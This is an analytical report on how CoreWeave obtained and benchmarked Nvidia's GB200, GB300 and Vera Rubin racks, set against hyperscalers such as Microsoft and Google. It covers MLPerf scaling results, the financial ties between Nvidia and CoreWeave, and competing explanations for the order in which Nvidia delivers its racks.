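The partnership collapsed within months. According to the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*, five people familiar with the matter said that Poolside had missed CoreWeave's deadline for bringing the first cluster online. CoreWeave said instead that both companies had chosen other paths for "strategic and timing reasons". Young (2026) also reported the collapse that April, in *Poolside Pursues New Partners for Texas Data Center Following CoreWeave Deal Breakdown*. The October announcement had presented the cluster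 and the Texas campus as separate plans, but CoreWeave confirmed that the partnership had ended, so the 40,000 GPUs shouldn't count as installed.

Nvidia reported in June 2026 that Midjourney, which makes image generators, was expanding a "large fleet" of Blackwell Ultra GPUs at CoreWeave to train its next image and video models. Nvidia did not give the number of GPUs.

The clearest evidence of CoreWeave's GB300 capacity is an MLPerf benchmark it had run by June 2026 on 8,192 GB300 GPUs in 2,048 nodes. That many GPUs require at least 114 racks, or 128 if CoreWeave used 64 GPUs in each. CoreWeave said the GPUs were part of the infrastructure its customers use rather than a cluster set aside for the test. By then, Microsoft had claimed to have the first large production cluster, with more than 4,600 GB300 GPUs.

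CoreWeave connected the 8,192 GPUs with Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version of Ethernet, whereas the first GB300 rack had used InfiniBand. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the July 2025 network design would perform at that size.

### Training on up to 8,192 GPUs

MLPerf Training v6.0, published in June 2026, included a new test based on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning each token passes through only a few of its many specialized parts. GPUs have to exchange data constantly to send tokens to the right parts, so the test puts heavy demands on the connections between GPUs.

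CoreWeave reached the quality target in 2.02 minutes, the fastest time in the round. As with the Llama test, this was a short benchmark run, and not the full training that the headline "CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes" might suggest. CoreWeave submitted three cluster sizes, and the last two columns below are calculated from its times:

| GB300 GPUs | Time in minutes | GPU-hours | Scaling efficiency |
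| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 | 69% |

CoreWeave described these results as "near-linear" in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of company statements that MLCommons publishes without endorsing. That description is reasonable for the first doubling of GPUs but not for the second. Four times as many GPUs made the run only 2.7 times as fast and used 46% more GPU-hours. CoreWeave also told customers that they could speed up training "without seeing diminishing returns from communication bottlenecks", but its own table shows diminishing returns. Part of the loss may come from the run being so short, since small delays matter more in a two-minute test.

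The GB300's faster four-bit arithmetic also contributed little to the record, because CoreWeave trained the model in an eight-bit format, for which the GB200 and GB300 have the same rated speed. Nvidia entered 8,192 GB200 GPUs in the same test and finished behind CoreWeave. The difference may be due to the GB300's extra memory, higher power limit or faster network, or to the two companies' software.

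Across the round, Nvidia reported that the GB300 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 with the same number of GPUs. It credited faster four-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit. CoreWeave's result on Llama 3.1 405B suggests a smaller gain. CoreWeave said its 9.77-minute run was about as fast as one on a GB200 system with a quarter more GPUs, so each GB300 did roughly 1.25 times as much work as a GB200.

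CoreWeave also compared the 9.77 minutes with Carina's 27.33 minutes a year earlier, a 2.8-fold speedup. It wrote that the gain "didn't come from adding more GPUs" and credited software. This is wrong, since the new run used 4,096 GPUs and Carina's used 2,496. The gain per GPU was about 1.7-fold, and the newer chips account for some of that.

### Inference gains from chips and software

On 1 April 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced its results in MLPerf Inference v6.0. On DeepSeek R1, each GB300 GPU produced 5,574 tokens per second in the server scenario, in which requests arrive over time and users wait for replies. This was 14% more than CoreWeave's GB200 result. In the offline scenario, each GB300 produced 9,821 tokens per second, 34% more.

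These percentages don't isolate the effect of the newer chip, because CoreWeave tested eight GB300 GPUs against 64 GB200 GPUs, and a model runs differently on eight GPUs than on 64. CoreWeave disclosed the GPU counts in footnotes, where it also noted that tokens per second per GPU isn't an official MLPerf measure. It also reported a 28% gain on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but assigned it to the offline scenario in one place and the server scenario in another.

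Software improved performance more than the new chip did in the server scenario. CoreWeave had entered eight GB300 GPUs in the previous round, v5.1. Six months later, the same number of GPUs handled twice as much work in the server scenario and 1.6 times as much offline. This comparison shows the effect of software more clearly because the hardware stayed the same.

The v6.1 results, five months after v6.0, included a full GB300 rack. On GPT-OSS-120B, it produced 16,118 tokens per second per GPU in the server scenario and 16,635 offline, which CoreWeave called the highest rates of any comparable entry. CoreWeave also reported that the older GB200 rack's server throughput on DeepSeek R1 had risen by 19.8%, to about 5,830 tokens per second per GPU, which exceeded the GB300's rate in April.

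## What early access shows about how Nvidia allocates its racks

When a new rack is scarce, Nvidia decides who gets it first and who gets most of the supply. CoreWeave was among the first to run each of three successive generations, although Microsoft ran the newest one before CoreWeave did. Hyperscalers received far more racks than CoreWeave.

### Who had each system first

Cloud companies announce different stages of a deployment, so the table lists the stage next to each date. Most are announcement dates, and the work may have happened earlier.

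| System | Date | Cloud | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB200 | 8 October 2024 | Microsoft | Servers running, apparently not an NVL72 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 19 November 2024 | CoreWeave | One rack brought up |
| GB200 | 19 November 2024 | Microsoft | Private preview for selected customers |
| GB200 NVL72 | 4 February 2025 | CoreWeave | General availability |
| GB300 NVL72 | 3 July 2025 | CoreWeave | Brought up, probably one rack |
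| GB300 NVL72 | 19 August 2025 | CoreWeave | Available to rent |
| GB300 NVL72 | October 2025 | Microsoft | 64-rack production cluster |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Mid-March 2026 | Microsoft | Brought up in a lab for validation |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1 June 2026 | CoreWeave | Brought up and validated |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | July 2026 | Google | Running for a first customer |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | July 2026 | Oracle | Racks running |
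| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Late July 2026 | Nebius | First rack received |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Early September 2026 | CoreWeave | Running for a first customer |

In an October 2024 post on X, which Neowin reproduced, Microsoft called Azure the "1st cloud running" Nvidia's Blackwell system, with GB200 servers. SDxCentral, citing Tom's Hardware, reported that the machine was at least one GB200 rack with an unknown number of GPUs, but not an NVL72. Microsoft therefore had the chips running six weeks before CoreWeave announced its first rack, though perhaps not in the 72-GPU design. On the day of CoreWeave's announcement, Microsoft also opened its GB200 machines to selected customers. The company blog post *Microsoft adopts NVIDIA Blackwell to power the next frontier of AI supercomputing* (MattVegas, 2024) called this the first private preview from any cloud.

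CoreWeave had its clearest lead with the GB300, announcing a deployment three months before Microsoft did. But Microsoft announced a finished cluster of 64 racks, so it must have received its first ones some time earlier.

Microsoft was ahead of CoreWeave with Vera Rubin, the 2026 successor to the GB300. In March, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was the first cloud to bring up a Vera Rubin NVL72 for validation. A few days later, Microsoft (2026) said that the rack was in its labs and that it would install Vera Rubin in its data centers over the next few months. CoreWeave (2026) announced on 1 June, about eleven weeks after Microsoft, that it had brought up and validated its own rack.

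Microsoft called itself the first "hyperscale cloud" to power on the system, and CoreWeave called itself the first "AI cloud provider" to bring it up, so both claims can be true. In a later post, CoreWeave called itself the first cloud provider, without the qualifier "AI", to bring up and validate the rack, which is true only if Microsoft had not yet finished validating its own.

Google also had a named customer on Vera Rubin before CoreWeave did. In July, Nvidia reported that Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up, was already testing its software on Google's first Vera Rubin instance. CoreWeave's first Vera Rubin customer, Cognition, started about six weeks later.

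*NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Nvidia's July list of clouds with running racks initially consisted of CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia soon added Nebius. Amazon was not on the list, but that doesn't show how many racks it had ordered. The table has no GB200 or GB300 dates for Google, Oracle or Amazon, so it doesn't establish whether CoreWeave was ahead of them in those generations.

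### Vera Rubin on CoreWeave's cloud

The Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. Its NVLink connections carry 260 terabytes per second across the rack, twice as much as the GB300's. CoreWeave's network between racks is also twice as fast, at 1.6 terabits per second per GPU. Dell supplied the servers, as it had for CoreWeave's first GB200 and GB300 racks.

In July, Nvidia published CoreWeave's first benchmark of the system. Running DeepSeek R1, the rack produced 10 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as a Grace Blackwell rack, matching the maximum Nvidia had been advertising.

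Cognition, which develops the Devin coding agent, brought up a Vera Rubin cluster at CoreWeave in early September. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Cognition measured up to 4.8 times a GB200 rack's total token throughput with its own SWE-2 model, and a 3.8-fold gain in output tokens during reinforcement learning. These gains are consistent with the tenfold figure because CoreWeave measured throughput per unit of power, while Cognition measured throughput alone. Cognition's numbers are more useful to a customer who rents by the rack.

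### Who received most of the racks

On its May 2025 earnings call, Nvidia told investors that major hyperscalers were "each deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks", or 72,000 GPUs, a week on average, as quoted by the venture investor Tunguz (2025). DIGITIMES reported the same figure without the word "each", which would make the total several times smaller.

The hyperscalers could not each have sustained a rate of 1,000 racks a week. At ServeTheHome's estimate of $3.7 million per rack, four hyperscalers buying at that rate would have spent about $190 billion in a quarter. Nvidia's data center revenue from all customers was about $39 billion in the quarter it was reporting, judging by the growth rate it gave a year later. Nvidia also said on the May 2025 call that Microsoft had deployed "tens of thousands" of Blackwell GPUs so far. At 1,000 racks a week, Microsoft would have passed that total within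 two weeks. The figure was more likely a combined rate for the hyperscalers, a recent peak, or both.

Even as a combined rate, 1,000 racks a week is very large compared with CoreWeave's known clusters. Carina's 39 racks equal less than seven hours of installations at that rate.

Microsoft's later deployments were also large. Buck's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World's First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI* puts the October 2025 cluster at 4,608 GPUs, or 64 full racks. Microsoft called it the first of many and planned to install hundreds of thousands of GB300 GPUs. By March 2026, it had deployed, in less than a year, hundreds of thousands of Grace Blackwell GPUs, counting both GB200s and GB300s.

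CoreWeave hasn't published a comparable count, but its electricity supply gives a rough upper limit. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave's active power grew from about 360 megawatts at the end of 2024 to more than 850 at the end of 2025. The added 490 megawatts could have run about 4,100 GB200 racks at 120 kilowatts each, or 294,000 GPUs, if all of it had gone to them. The real number must be lower, since cooling and other hardware also use power. CoreWeave may still have received a substantial share of Nvidia's racks, many more than its benchmark entries show.

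Hyperscalers bought about as much from Nvidia in one quarter as CoreWeave expects to spend on all its capital projects in 2026. Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) put data center revenue at $75 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for about half of that, or roughly $37 billion, according to AI Sheet Report (2026), a market newsletter. Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) reported that CoreWeave expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for the whole year. Only part of that spending goes to Nvidia.

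These totals overstate the division between the two groups, because hyperscalers also rent GPUs from neoclouds. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to Fortune, so Microsoft used many of the GPUs that Nvidia sold to CoreWeave.

### The money between Nvidia and CoreWeave

Nvidia is CoreWeave's main chip supplier, a shareholder and a customer. In January 2026, it bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each. Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA* gives the number of shares as 22,935,780.

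That purchase alone equals 4.2% of the 545.6 million shares listed in CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Increases Stake as CoreWeave* (2026) reported that the purchase nearly doubled Nvidia's holding. If Nvidia sold none of its earlier shares, it would have owned between 8% and 9% of the company that spring.

Estimates of Nvidia's earlier stake in CoreWeave differ. Fortune gave 1.21% in March 2025, while eWeek's *Nvidia Makes $2B CoreWeave Investment for AI Factories Buildout* (2026) gave 6.6% for the months before the new purchase. One possible reason is that CoreWeave's founders hold shares with extra votes, so an investor's share of the votes can be much smaller than its share of the stock.

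The $2 billion equaled about a quarter of the $7.7 billion that CoreWeave spent on property and equipment in the first three months of 2026. Much of CoreWeave's equipment comes from Nvidia, so Nvidia probably got some of its investment back as revenue. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) described the investment as the latest of the "circular financing deals" that had raised fears of a bubble.

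Nvidia also promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. The commitment lasts until April 2032 under a September 2025 order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025), the order is part of an April 2023 agreement, and Nvidia said the order guarantees that computing capacity will be in place when needed. The $6.3 billion is a commitment to buy services, although eWeek described it as an investment.

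The $6.3 billion order was larger than CoreWeave's 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion. A year after the companies signed it, it equaled only about 5% of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog of contracted future revenue. The promise lowers the risk for CoreWeave and its lenders, but customers' contracts now matter much more.

These commitments cover shares and unsold capacity, not the delivery of chips. The closest thing to a promise of supply is in the January 2026 announcement, in which CoreWeave (2026) and Nvidia said they "intend to" deploy several generations of hardware through "early adoption", including Rubin. They gave no quantity or delivery date, and the announcement included a warning that further agreements might not be completed. In its annual report, CoreWeave lists its reliance on a few suppliers for important equipment as a risk and says any disruption could delay its expansion.

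### Did Nvidia favor a company it partly owns?

If Nvidia favored CoreWeave because of its stake in the company, CoreWeave should have received new systems before similar clouds did, and its lead should have grown as Nvidia's stake grew.

There is some evidence that Nvidia favors CoreWeave. The two companies announced the $2 billion purchase and the plan for early adoption of Rubin in the same press release. CoreWeave then validated its first Vera Rubin rack more than seven weeks before Nvidia reported that Nebius had received one. Since validation takes time, CoreWeave's lead in delivery was probably longer.

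But CoreWeave's lead over Microsoft disappeared just after Nvidia made its largest known purchase of CoreWeave shares. Before that purchase, CoreWeave had called itself the first AI cloud provider to offer access to the H100, H200 and GB200, in a statement published by Switch.

Nvidia also gave other neoclouds early access to new products. It said Nebius got "early access" to Vera Rubin because the two companies collaborated closely on testing the whole system, and it named Lambda among the first adopters of its new optical network switches. Nvidia invests in neoclouds other than CoreWeave, so these cases don't separate the effect of its investments from that of technical cooperation.

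Nvidia said the January investment reflected its confidence in CoreWeave's business, team and strategy. On its May 2026 earnings call, it described investments in its suppliers and customers as critical to the market's development and to "our long-term position". Nvidia thus acknowledged a strategic motive, but that doesn't show that it gives customers earlier delivery in exchange for shares. CoreWeave's early deployments may also have encouraged the investment, since a supplier has good reason to invest in a customer that installs its products quickly.

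### Does Nvidia prefer clouds without their own chips?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design AI chips that could replace some of Nvidia's, while CoreWeave designs none and depends on Nvidia's success. Nvidia therefore has a reason to help neoclouds like CoreWeave grow, so that it relies less on a few very large customers that are also potential competitors.

Microsoft and Google did not wait longer than the neoclouds, even though they should have if this motive determined the order of delivery. Microsoft had both the GB200 and Vera Rubin running before CoreWeave did, and Google had a customer on Vera Rubin before Nebius announced its first rack. Amazon's absence from the July list fits the theory, but Google also has its own chips and was on the list.

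A wish to rely less on its largest customers would explain Nvidia's financial support for CoreWeave better than it explains Nvidia's deliveries. Barclays saw the $6.3 billion commitment as a way for Nvidia to diversify away from those customers, according to a summary in Particle.news' *CoreWeave Rallies on $6.3 Billion Nvidia Backstop for Unsold Cloud Capacity*. In January 2026, Nvidia also agreed in principle to use its financial strength to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings, which hyperscalers can pay for themselves.

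Nvidia hasn't said it ranks customers by whether they design chips. On the May 2026 call, it described its Blackwell supply as spread across hyperscalers, developers of AI models, AI clouds and governments. It also said demand for the GB300 was particularly strong among hyperscalers and leading model developers, which suggests it was willing to sell large quantities to companies with rival chips.

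### Was CoreWeave simply ready sooner?

CoreWeave attributes its early access to engineering. In its annual report, it credits closed-loop liquid cooling with helping it be among the first to deploy new chips at scale. For Vera Rubin, it built a programmable valve for each rack, so that technicians can shut off one rack's coolant without disturbing others on the same loop. It also built a controller that combines readings from the rack's power, cooling and leak sensors. Buck, the Nvidia vice president quoted in the June announcement, praised this "full-stack, end-to-end approach".

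If CoreWeave's readiness affects how Nvidia allocates racks, CoreWeave should be faster when a new rack resembles an earlier one. It was faster with the GB300, which resembles the GB200, offering it for rent after 47 days compared with 77 for the GB200. With Vera Rubin, a new design, about three months passed between validation and the first customer. The Vera Rubin interval covers different stages from the other two, so the comparison is approximate.

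Readiness also explains why Microsoft was early. In January 2026, Microsoft wrote that it had planned its data centers years in advance for Rubin's power, cooling and network requirements. But if both companies were ready, readiness can't explain which one received a rack first.

A cloud's readiness to install racks probably has more influence on how many it can accept than on whether it gets the first one. CoreWeave needed only one suitable room for its first GB200 and GB300 racks, and it used Switch's. Installing thousands of racks takes hundreds of megawatts of power, cooling equipment and staff who can keep the racks running.

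### The publicity value of one rack

A first delivery is cheap publicity for everyone involved. A single rack is a tiny sale for Nvidia, but CoreWeave, Dell, Switch and Vertiv all published announcements about CoreWeave's early racks. If publicity was a main purpose, we would expect first deliveries to be small and suppliers to promote them long before customers can use the racks.

CoreWeave's first deliveries fit this description. In June 2026, Michael Dell, Dell's chief executive, described the new installation as "the first NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 rack". Microsoft already had one running by then, so the statement is wrong unless he meant the first rack from his company. Microsoft's first Vera Rubin system was also in a lab, and Microsoft promoted it just as quickly.

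CoreWeave benefits from such news for longer than a few days. It told shareholders in its annual report that it was "consistently the first to bring next-generation hardware to market", citing the GB200 and GB300. A year earlier, it said in its stock market filing that it often launched services on new Nvidia systems before its rivals, according to CRN.

Early access also helps CoreWeave win customers. Vellante (2026), in *CoreWeave's next test*, analyzed 13 interviews with customers and prospects and concluded that GPU scarcity brings buyers to CoreWeave, while performance, cost and day-to-day operations give them reasons to stay. The sample is small, and the publisher, SiliconANGLE, also hosts events with CoreWeave.

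Neither Nvidia nor CoreWeave has said that publicity influenced the order of delivery. Publicity explains why a supplier would send one rack early and announce it widely, but any well-known cloud could have provided it. CoreWeave's readiness better explains why Nvidia chose it repeatedly, and Nvidia's financial interest may have helped.

CoreWeave's early deliveries may reflect Dell's priorities as well as Nvidia's, since Dell built CoreWeave's first rack in all three generations. Nvidia decides how many chips each manufacturer gets, but a manufacturer can have its own reasons for choosing which customer receives its first finished rack.
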